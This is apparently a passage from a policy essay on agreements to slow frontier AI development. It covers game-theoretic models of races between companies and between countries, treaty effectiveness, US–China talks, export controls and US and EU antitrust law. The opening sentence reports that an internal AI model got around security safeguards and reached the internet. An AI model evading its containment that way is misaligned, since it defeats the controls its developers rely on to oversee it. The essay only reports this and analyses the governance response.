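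Before Anthropic's six-week delay in November, OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The delays show that both companies were willing to accept some competitive disadvantage, but neither company made its delay conditional on the other's, so we can't tell from them whether a conditional agreement would work. Amodei called Anthropic's six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). In Gan's example with three evenly matched companies, finishing six weeks late would lower a company's chance of winning the prize from 33 to about 31 percent.

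### If one or two of three companies slow down

In Gan's three-company model, when one company slows its research to the common-rule level, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the industry gets 27 percent of the risk reduction it would get if all three followed the rule. A milder limit achieves a similar share. If one company cuts research to 10 percent, its rivals cut theirs to 46 percent, and the industry gets 30 percent of the risk reduction it would get if all three adopted that limit.

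The rivals slow down at all because they now have more to lose. Suppose each company keeps 1 whoever wins, and the winner also gets a prize of 3. When all three companies are level, each expects 1 + 3/3 = 2, and a one-month head start is worth 2.5 percent of that. When one company drops back, the other two each expect almost 1 + 3/2 = 2.5, and a one-month head start is worth only about 2.25 percent of that. This effect is fragile, because if the prize were less than three times what each company keeps anyway, a small slowdown by one of the three would lead its rivals to speed up.

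Gan does not report what happens if two of the three companies slow down, but the result follows from the same equations. In the table below, a value of 1 is what each company can expect when all three race.

| Companies at the common-rule level | Payoff to each company that slows | Payoff to each company that doesn't | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1.0 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 57% |
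| 2 | 1.8 | 5.7 | 17% |
| 3 | 3.3 | none | 6% |

The second company to slow down makes far more difference than the first, because two outsiders still have each other to race against. A single outsider would finish almost three years before the other two and have an 86 percent chance of winning the prize. It would have little reason to hurry and a lot to lose in a catastrophe, so it would cut its own research to just under 4 percent.

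The incentives to sign are similar to those in the ten-firm example. A company does better by staying out, however many others have slowed. Under a contract that needs all three signatures, each company would get 3.3 instead of 1 if all signed. But if one refuses, the other two still get 1.8 by going ahead, and the holdout gets 5.7. The model probably overstates the appeal of a two-company agreement, because it assumes that the signatories would stick to their pace for years while a rival pulled far ahead.

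### The outsiders in practice

A contract between American companies would leave out several developers, who could still race each other. Chinese developers such as Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu are the most obvious examples. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are even harder to bring under a contract. If the developer of such a model later signed, the contract would not bind people who already had copies, and they could keep improving the model.

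How long the signatories can wait without being overtaken depends on how far ahead they are. If the best open-weight models are about three months behind the best public closed models, a signatory with an even stronger unreleased model would be more than three months ahead. The gap might also close more slowly if the leaders slowed down, because followers learn from the leaders' products and published research.

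New companies could also enter. When the leaders slow down, a newcomer has less ground to make up, and investors may see an opening. The signatories' own employees could start some of these companies, just as a group of OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic. A contract between companies does not bind their researchers, and California, where most of these companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. A researcher who is tired of waiting can therefore also join an existing company outside the agreement.

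### Chips, cloud access and customers

Signatories can try to make staying outside less attractive. In the ten-firm example, once three firms have signed, an outsider is always 1.5 better off staying out than joining. A sanction that lowered every outsider's payoff by more than 1.5 would therefore lead them all to join. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that a climate treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance, but warned that strong trade restrictions may not be credible.

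Sanctions work better for completing an agreement than for starting one. Suppose a sanction costs each signatory 0.2 in lost business for every outsider punished. Three signatories would each lose 1.4 by punishing seven outsiders but gain only 0.5 from the agreement, so no one would take the threat seriously. Nine signatories would each lose only 0.2 by punishing one holdout and would still have 6.3 left.

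Signatories have the most leverage over outsiders through computing power. Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI developers use, and Google designs its own chips and rents out computing power. A contract could forbid signatories to supply outsiders, if competition law allows rivals to jointly refuse to deal with someone. It would have to include the big cloud companies, but Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the White House Accord. Large customers could also promise to buy AI only from signatories. That might sway a start-up that depends on business customers, but it would do little about a model that people can download for free.

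American companies have less influence over Chinese developers, so they rely on the US government to restrict chip exports. Anthropic's scenario for 2028 described how Chinese companies could catch up with American ones and even overtake them if the government left loopholes in its controls on computing power. Amodei supports three bills on chips, and he answers the objection about China by saying that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with him on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

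### Whether a slower leader gets overtaken

The objection is that a leading company that slows down gives the lead to a less careful one. Anthropic accepts part of this, and warned in June that a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe".

How long the signatories keep their lead depends on how much they slow down. Suppose they are three months ahead and outsiders continue at full speed. The signatories lose their lead after six months if they work at half speed, and after 15 months if they work at 80 percent of full speed. In both cases, the outsiders catch up when the signatories have delayed their own progress by three months, the length of their original lead.

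Three months could be useful if a specific problem needed fixing, but it is far less than the extra "year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. To gain that much time without being overtaken, the signatories would have to slow the outsiders too. If chip controls held the outsiders to 70 percent of full speed, the signatories could also slow to 70 percent and keep their lead indefinitely.

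The contract could also release its signatories once an outsider was, say, only a month behind them. At half speed, the limit would last four months, and companies might be more willing to sign if they knew they could not be overtaken. But someone would have to judge how far behind the outsider was, without any right to inspect its unreleased models. A signatory that wanted to race again would have an incentive to say that the outsider was catching up.

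## Why agreements between governments may be weaker or stronger

A contract between American companies leaves Chinese developers free to race, whereas a treaty between the US and China could restrain developers in both countries. But nobody can force a powerful state to keep a treaty.

### Courts, exits and delays

If OpenAI broke a contract with Google, a US court could order OpenAI to pay damages and could seize its assets if it refused. No court can do this to a great power. In 1986, the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had acted unlawfully by supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua and owed compensation. The United States ignored the ruling and vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that called for compliance. China rejected a 2016 arbitration ruling against its claims in the South China Sea.

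This advantage of contracts depends on the companies sharing a legal system, or at least keeping assets where a court can reach them. A US court could rule against the Chinese developer Moonshot but might find little to seize. A Chinese court might refuse to enforce an arbitration award, or the Chinese government might forbid the company to pay. A contract between American and Chinese companies might therefore be hardly easier to enforce than a treaty.

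States can also leave many treaties lawfully. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 let either side withdraw on six months' notice, and the United States did so in 2002. Elections make such exits more likely. The United States joined the Paris Agreement on climate change in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026. A company's new chief executive cannot cancel a predecessor's contracts in this way if a court can enforce them. But a contract with a generous exit clause is no harder to leave than a treaty with one.

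The claim that companies can act faster than governments does not depend on a shared legal system. The US can ratify a treaty only if two thirds of the Senate consents, and in 1999 the Senate rejected a nuclear test ban treaty that President Clinton had signed three years earlier. However, presidents can make many international agreements without the Senate. Companies may also be slower than they seem. Six of them signed the White House Accord 17 days after Amodei's September essay, but the accord had no penalties, and their lawyers would take longer over a contract that put billions of dollars at risk.

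Military secrecy is a more lasting problem for governments. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness needed to verify it can threaten a country's security. Companies have found it easier to admit outsiders, as Anthropic did with METR. But a company that does classified work has military secrets too, and its government could bar evaluators from seeing them.

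### How well treaties have worked

Steven Hoffman and colleagues spent ten years reviewing research on the effects of treaties. They found 224 quantitative studies among 24,096 records, according to Hoffman's summary in Democracy Without Borders, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Their 2022 meta-analysis combined the results of the 82 better studies.

Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. They found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Some treaties may even have done harm. Studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments gained diplomatic credit by signing and faced few consequences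 for ignoring it.

Outside trade and finance, the only design feature associated with better results was enforcement, which included financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

This only indirectly supports the case for contracts with penalties. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, and those treaties would then have worked without the penalties. The result on transparency is also less discouraging for AI than it looks. When a government mistreats its own citizens, other governments often do nothing because they have little to lose. But a country that raises tariffs hurts its trading partners, which can raise theirs in response. Rivals in an AI race likewise have a strong reason to respond to what monitoring reveals.

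The review also covered only treaties among more than two countries, so it provides little evidence about a possible treaty between the United States and China. It found signs that treaties negotiated by larger groups had smaller effects, which is mildly encouraging for an agreement between two countries.

Slow ratification may matter less than critics of treaties suppose. Studies found the largest effects when they measured from the date of signing, much smaller effects when they measured from ratification, and none when they measured from entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the contacts and expectations negotiation creates may matter more than the legal process that follows. But governments may also sign when they have already decided to change their policies.

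The best-known success is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which, according to Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30*, phased out 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances worldwide. It restricted trade in these substances with countries that stayed out, and a fund later helped poorer members pay for the change, so joining was attractive even without a world court. AI is a harder case because a country that gives up the most capable AI has no comparable substitute, whereas manufacturers could replace the banned chemicals and go on selling refrigerators.

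### A race between two countries

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organization RAND, examines when two countries would hold back without anyone to enforce an agreement. In its model, each country chooses either a careful pace or an accelerated one. The country that develops AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country is first with probability x < ½. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

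By accelerating alone, a country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better chance of winning and loses c. If the gain is larger, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, it is an assurance game. Suppose A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, so that the gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2. A country's payoffs are then:

| | Danger costs 1 | Danger costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
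| It is careful alone | 3 | 1 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |

If the danger from accelerating is set at 1, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If it is set at 3, both would hold back if each trusted the other to. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too, however great the danger, because the rival alone already exposes both to all of it. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerated projects were more dangerous than one.

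If the players were companies under one court, an average fine of more than 2 would make the careful pace best for each of them in both columns. Countries have to rely on retaliation, which takes time. In another version of the model, they choose again in every round until one of them develops AGI. Suppose the danger counts as a loss of 1. In a round without AGI, each country gets 1 if both are careful and 0.5 if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets 1.5 and its rival gets nothing. The threat to accelerate forever after a breach keeps both careful only if the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below 50 percent. An agreement that relies on retaliation would therefore be weakest when AGI was close. A fine would still deter companies then, provided a court could collect it from the winner.

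### Trading knowledge for restraint

The leading country could offer a rival benefits instead of threatening it. In a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Their precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and receive help with civilian nuclear power.

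Paying the laggard in cash would be simpler than sharing knowledge, but it fails without a court to enforce the deal. If the leader pays once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it can stop paying once the laggard can no longer catch up, and a laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its word. Companies in one legal system don't need to share knowledge for this purpose, because a court can make the leader pay and the laggard stop racing.

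The pact also depends on how far the laggard is behind the leader. When early AI advances bring only small benefits, the leader can persuade the laggard to stay out of the race if the laggard is far enough behind. When those benefits and the reward for coming first are both large, the laggard has to be close enough that the leader is worried into making a deal. Under some conditions, a pact works only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. Stafford and Trager find that such pacts can work even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

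They argue that the bargain can work because about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have. They acknowledge that protection by nuclear-armed allies also contributed to this restraint, and that critics blame civilian assistance for spreading weapons technology. The critics' objection is stronger for AI. A reactor is recognizably different from a bomb, but a discovery that makes an AI better at medical research may also make it better at designing its successor.

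### How long a pause between countries could last

In Gan's paper, two countries agree to stop capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research. If the country that is six months behind secretly resumed capability research, it would need 12 months to catch up, because it makes most of its progress by learning from the leader and has less left to learn as the gap narrows. The leader would have that long to discover the breach and restart its own research.

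Gan chose the payoffs for illustration. Before monitoring costs, the pause is worth 2.5 to each country, an unanswered breach is worth 3.2 to the country that cheats, and an open race is worth 1.

1. A country that cheats gets 1 if its rival finds out in time, because the race resumes, and 3.2 if not.
2. With a 32 percent chance of discovery, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5. That is no better than keeping the agreement, so a 32 percent chance is enough to deter.
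3. The less time there is to discover a breach, the more monitoring it takes to reach 32 percent. Each country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so it will pay at most 1.5 for monitoring.

Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause. A breach that begins later therefore succeeds sooner, even though neither country's AI has changed:

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the pause after that cost |
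|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, the countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would hold until month 31.8, after which too little of the pause would remain for a cheating country to catch up. If it cost twice as much, the countries would not start the pause.

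The only punishment for cheating in this game is that the rival resumes the race. If a court could also fine a cheater 2.2, the chance of discovery needed to deter cheating would fall from 32 to 16 percent, and the agreement would hold until month 31.8 at the original monitoring cost. The fine would matter even more between close rivals. A follower with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up, so at Gan's costs two such countries could not start a pause. With the fine they could, though the pause would last less than a year. The leading American AI companies are also close rivals, so a court would be more valuable to them than to a country with a comfortable lead.

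A fine would also avoid a problem with the threat to race. At the risk levels in Gan's main scenario, an open race is so dangerous that the leader would at first rather tolerate cheating than start one. The leader's threat to race becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement holds only from then until month 10.4.

Even so, a contract among the leading country's companies could not replace an agreement with the follower. In this scenario, the risk of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race, 29 percent if the leading country alone pauses for 12 months, and 27 percent if both pause for 12 months. For the first year, then, a contract that covered every company in the leading country could do nearly as much as a treaty. But by the end of that year the follower has caught up, and the leading country cannot keep pausing alone without giving up its lead.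 A joint pause can continue, and after 24 months it lowers the risk to 7 percent.

These figures assume that all danger ends once either country completes the takeoff period. If the follower's AI stays dangerous until the follower also finishes, a 24-month joint pause leaves a 79 percent risk. In that case, a treaty would also have to cover what happens after the pause.

### What governments can impose

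Governments can restrain companies that have not agreed to anything. In June 2026, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) described the result as a licensing system in practice.

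The government stopped Anthropic faster than any rival could have through a contract, even with a good case for an injunction. But withdrawing one company's models and allowing them back 19 days later did not create a common rule. By early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Unless the rule is published, a company deciding whether to slow down cannot know that the government will hold its competitors to the same limit.

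European powers are more clearly defined. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could therefore be fined up to $1.5 billion, far less than the $21 billion that a one-month head start might be worth on Gan's figures. Losing the European market could cost much more. These powers also apply to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe, whether or not they have signed an agreement.

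Governments could gain still more influence by controlling hardware. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a possible system of restraint that combines limits on training computation, restrictions on research, consolidation of AI hardware, and international verification. As first steps, it recommends that governments track AI chips and keep the supply chain concentrated. Companies could agree among themselves to register their chips, but only a government can require everyone else to do so.

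Research is harder to police than hardware because a few people can test an idea on a small number of chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how governments could check compliance with a ban on certain research. It suggests that they might also have to ban work that endangers the verification system, such as methods for training a model across many separate sites. Inspectors could come from a technical body staffed by several signatory countries, but the choice of inspectors affects both the security risk and whether governments would accept them.

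### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have put very little in writing about AI. In September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they agreed to establish an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists this commitment, and the White House published nearly the same text with "super intelligence" in place of "AI", as ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows. Both versions mention exchanging views on "risks and benefits", but neither limits what either country may develop.

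According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. An incident channel could help during a future pause if one country mistook an accident for a breach, but it would not show either country how fast the other was advancing. *The Closing Window* proposes that governments share the locations of major data centres and updates on their internal AI capabilities. This would come closer to what Gan's game requires.

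Other statements from the September visit are one side's account of a conversation. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to China's summary of the talks, Xi told Trump the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. That is an offer to cooperate rather than a commitment by both countries.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same article noted that the United States had tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military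 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). However, Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) pointed out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

Even if Bessent's account is accurate, a rule about military decisions would not slow the development of more capable AI. The two governments have agreed to talk, but there is no public sign that they have begun to negotiate how fast to develop AI.

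### What a contract needs from governments

Companies that made an agreement without governments would still depend on public courts to enforce it, even if private arbitrators settled the disputes. Governments can also override a contract. Under the Defense Production Act, the US president can require companies to give priority to orders needed for national defence, and a company is not liable for damages if obeying makes it break another contract. A president who feared losing to China might try to use this power against an agreement to slow down. Competition law would also have to allow the agreement. If the companies wanted Chinese developers to sign, they would need Beijing's permission as well as Washington's.

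## Whether competition law permits such contracts

Two AI companies in a race can face the same payoffs as two competing shops. Both shops earn more if both charge high prices, but each gains by undercutting the other, so prices fall and customers benefit. Competition law, called antitrust law in the US, stops firms from agreeing to escape this kind of prisoner's dilemma. A contract to slow AI development would be such an agreement, so its signatories would have to persuade a court that the law allows it.

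### What an illegal contract is worth

US courts do not enforce promises that federal law forbids, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Kaiser Steel v. Mullins* (1982). In the two-firm game, this removes the fine, so a company that cuts its safety effort while its rival keeps to the contract gets 9 again. If the rival sues, the company can answer that the contract was illegal from the start. Some promises may still be enforceable. In *Kelly v. Kosuga* (1959), the Court made a buyer pay for onions even though the deal had included a promise to keep onions off the market. An AI company might likewise have to pay for safety tests that a rival had already run for it, but not for breaking an illegal limit on development speed.

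Using arbitration would not let the companies avoid competition law. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Eco Swiss* (1999) that competition law counts as public policy, so national courts can refuse to uphold an award that breaches it.

The signatories could also owe damages. In the United States, people who lose money because of an antitrust violation can sue for three times their loss. Each firm in the game gains 2 when both keep up their safety effort instead of cutting it, so a 25 percent chance of a judgment costing 8 would cancel the gain.

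For real companies, damages might matter less than losing the power to enforce the contract. Suppose 20 million subscribers each pay $240 a year, and a slowdown makes their subscriptions worth 10 percent less. They would lose $480 million a year, or $1.44 billion after trebling, far less than the $21 billion that a one-month head start might be worth on Gan's figures. But business customers could claim much more, and a court can make any one signatory pay the whole sum.

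### Two tests for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. A plaintiff must prove an agreement. A company that slows down on its own does not break Section 1, and neither do rivals that only watch each other and adapt, since the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel conduct is not enough. Fudenberg and Koh's firms could therefore pace lawfully if each only responded to what it saw the other do. Section 1 would apply if they agreed to pace, even informally.

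If there was an agreement, the court usually applies one of two tests. Agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output are normally illegal per se, meaning the court does not consider the companies' reasons. Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, which requires the plaintiff to show harm to competition. The companies can respond by showing a benefit to competition, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

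Courts sometimes exempt an output restriction from the per se rule. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, mentions that they may do so when judges have little experience with the type of arrangement, or when an industry needs some restraints for its product to exist. College football is the standard example of such an industry, because teams cannot play without agreeing on rules. *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) established this point, but the Court still struck down the NCAA's limits on televised games.

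### From shared findings to a joint pause

The legal risk depends on what the companies promise each other. No court is known to have ruled on such terms in an AI contract, so the table gives only the likely treatment in the United States.

| Term | Likely treatment | What would add to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety findings | Rule of reason, and usually lawful | Including prices, customers or release dates |
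| Common testing standards | Rule of reason, and often lawful | Writing the standard to shut out a rival |
| Conditions for releasing a model | Uncertain | Letting one company's failed test block another's release |
| A limit on the speed of development | Serious risk of per se illegality | Leaving out any link to a specific danger |
| A joint pause | Highest risk of per se illegality | Setting no end date |

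AI companies have already collaborated in some of the ways that carry less antitrust risk. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that they may have left out unreleased models for fear of antitrust scrutiny. Access to an unreleased model could show a company what its competitor is about to sell.

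Companies have used safety standards to exclude competitors. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring packed a fire-safety association's meeting to keep plastic conduit out of its model code. The Supreme Court let the plastic producer's antitrust claim stand, but recognized that private standards can benefit consumers if the process keeps out people with an economic interest in restricting competition. Leading AI companies could face the same complaint if they wrote tests that only they could afford to run.

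A company that promises an auditor not to release its own model if it is unsafe does little to restrict competition. In the single-auditor version of *Coordinated Pausing*, each developer would sign separately with the auditor. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a direct agreement between developers, particularly if the tests are objective and leave the auditor no discretion. But one developer's failed test would still restrict the others' output. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it would matter whether it only reported its findings or also passed messages between them about how fast each should go.

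A joint pause is the hardest case, and strengthening it increases the legal risk. Felstead points out that commitment, notification, verification and penalties for defecting would make a pause effective, but would also prove that competitors had agreed to one. A vague understanding would be harder for a plaintiff to prove, but signatories could ignore it more easily.

The same law applies to other contracts that could weaken the race. Two Tucson newspapers pooled their profits, much as AI companies might split the prize, and the Supreme Court found this illegal in *Citizen Publishing v. United States* (1969). A joint refusal to sell chips or cloud services to outsiders could be an unlawful boycott. OpenAI's promise to assist a rival that is close to AGI could also raise legal problems. Felstead notes that OpenAI can stop competing unilaterally, but the rival would presumably have to consent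 to its help, which would create an agreement that could restrict output.

### The engineers who pleaded safety

The main precedent against a safety defence is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, and that judges should not reconsider this industry by industry. The Court added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act.

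AI companies could try to distinguish their case. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient because the risks are catastrophic, widespread and borne mostly by people outside any transaction. The last distinction is weak, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired an engineer. The scale of the harm does differ, but the Court's reasoning did not depend on it.

The engineers' case leaves more room for agreements that improve competition. The Court accepted that ethical rules might do this, for example by preventing deception. Common tests could help customers compare the safety of models, which they can hardly do now, and courts recognize that benefit under the rule of reason. Companies could also argue that a catastrophe would destroy the market, so some restraint is necessary to keep AI products available. This argument borrows from the college football case and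 is untested. It is also close to saying that competition is too dangerous for AI, and the Court rejected that kind of argument from the engineers.

In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court again rejected the argument that restraints on competition should be excused because they serve social aims, and said that the colleges could ask Congress for an exemption.

### How European law differs

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". The European Commission has fined carmakers for agreeing not to compete on cleaner exhausts. An agreement that breaks the article is automatically void.

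Article 101(3) makes an exception for an agreement that meets four conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- Every restriction in it is indispensable to that benefit.
- It does not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

European law is more open to a safety argument than American law, because it has no per se rule and any agreement can in principle qualify for an exemption. The Commission's 2023 guidelines also accept some benefits to society at large, if the people who benefit largely overlap with the consumers in the market. Preventing an AI catastrophe could meet this condition, since a catastrophe would harm subscribers along with everyone else.

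The other conditions are harder to meet. The companies would have to prove the benefit, although nobody has measured how much a month of delay reduces the danger. Game theory could help them meet the third condition by showing why none of them would slow down enough alone. To meet the fourth, they would have to keep competing on price, features and service. A pause that covered every leading developer might still fail that condition, since these companies compete mainly to build better models.

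The companies must also judge for themselves whether they qualify. The Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, so Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, slightly overstated the contrast between America, where Amodei wanted a waiver, and Europe, where there was supposedly nobody to ask. But the Commission's leadership does not seem eager to give such guidance. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported in September that Europe's top antitrust enforcer saw competition as a protection against the dangers of AI. An American exemption would not protect the companies from European fines, which can reach 10 percent of worldwide turnover.

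### The request for a waiver

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that it would help if the US government mediated talks between AI companies, or at least enabled them by granting a "narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety. Two days later, Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin.

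The two statements are compatible if they concern different activities. A company can admit evaluators, publish test results and share some safety findings without a waiver. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. But a waiver for conversations, which is all Amodei asked for in that sentence, would not obviously cover a contract that limits how fast its signatories develop AI.

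The reaction in Washington was hostile. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said at a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an antitrust exemption, because they could collude and stifle competition, the Associated Press reported. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In October, the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", in the words of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. By then the companies had approached both Congress and regulators about what Law360 called a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, although Amodei had called his waiver narrow.

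Another senior American official was less dismissive, saying in September that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. The companies had little official guidance. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. On 23 February 2026 they opened an inquiry into replacing them and told businesses to consult the statutes and case law in the meantime, according to the American Action Forum, a research group. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favours free markets, used the inquiry to ask for specific guidance on AI safety. The agencies were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and neither is known to have issued guidance on AI safety agreements since.

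### The lawsuit of 18 September

Six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. They pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they claim that the four companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly and that this makes the subscriptions worth less. They want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

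The plaintiffs rely on press reports and the executives' own words, not on leaked emails or secret witnesses. They say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the approving replies as the acceptance, and they cite Lehane's remarks about joint safety work. They also say that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent.

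The plaintiffs object to private companies deciding together whether to slow down. They accept that each company may slow down by itself and, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), that each may ask the government for regulation. They do not say that the safety concerns are fake.

The best precedent for finding an agreement is probably *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). The manager of a cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, naming all of them as recipients, and asked each to impose the same restrictions on rival cinemas. The Supreme Court allowed the inference that the distributors had agreed with one another, because each knew the others had received the same invitation and each went along with it. Amodei's invitation was even more public than the manager's letter.

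But the distributors had imposed the restrictions, whereas the September statements set no speed or date for anyone. The only specific promise Altman matched was to admit evaluators, which does not limit output. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the companies' models were worse than they would otherwise have been. So the case looks like weak evidence of an actual slowdown agreement. A signed contract that limited the speed of development would remove the plaintiffs' greatest difficulty.

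No ruling in the case was known as of 6 December 2026. Even if the lawsuit fails, it could discourage the unilateral restraint that its plaintiffs say they accept. In November, Amodei described Anthropic's new delays as "voluntary and unilateral", a description that would also help in an antitrust defense. If OpenAI now adopted the same 14-day wait, the plaintiffs might present it as further evidence of an agreement.

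### Whether a slowdown protects the leaders

Critics suspect that the companies want an exemption for commercial reasons. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse, although it offers its own plan for safety talks. Karpf noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. In the September essay, Amodei described coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

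Rivals can have a selfish reason to slow down together even if AI is perfectly safe. If each spends billions on training mainly to keep up with the others, they all save money by stopping. Both firms in the table prefer 6 to 4, but a court could not tell from that preference alone whether they had avoided a disaster or an expense. Their willingness to sign is therefore poor evidence that the contract benefits the public.

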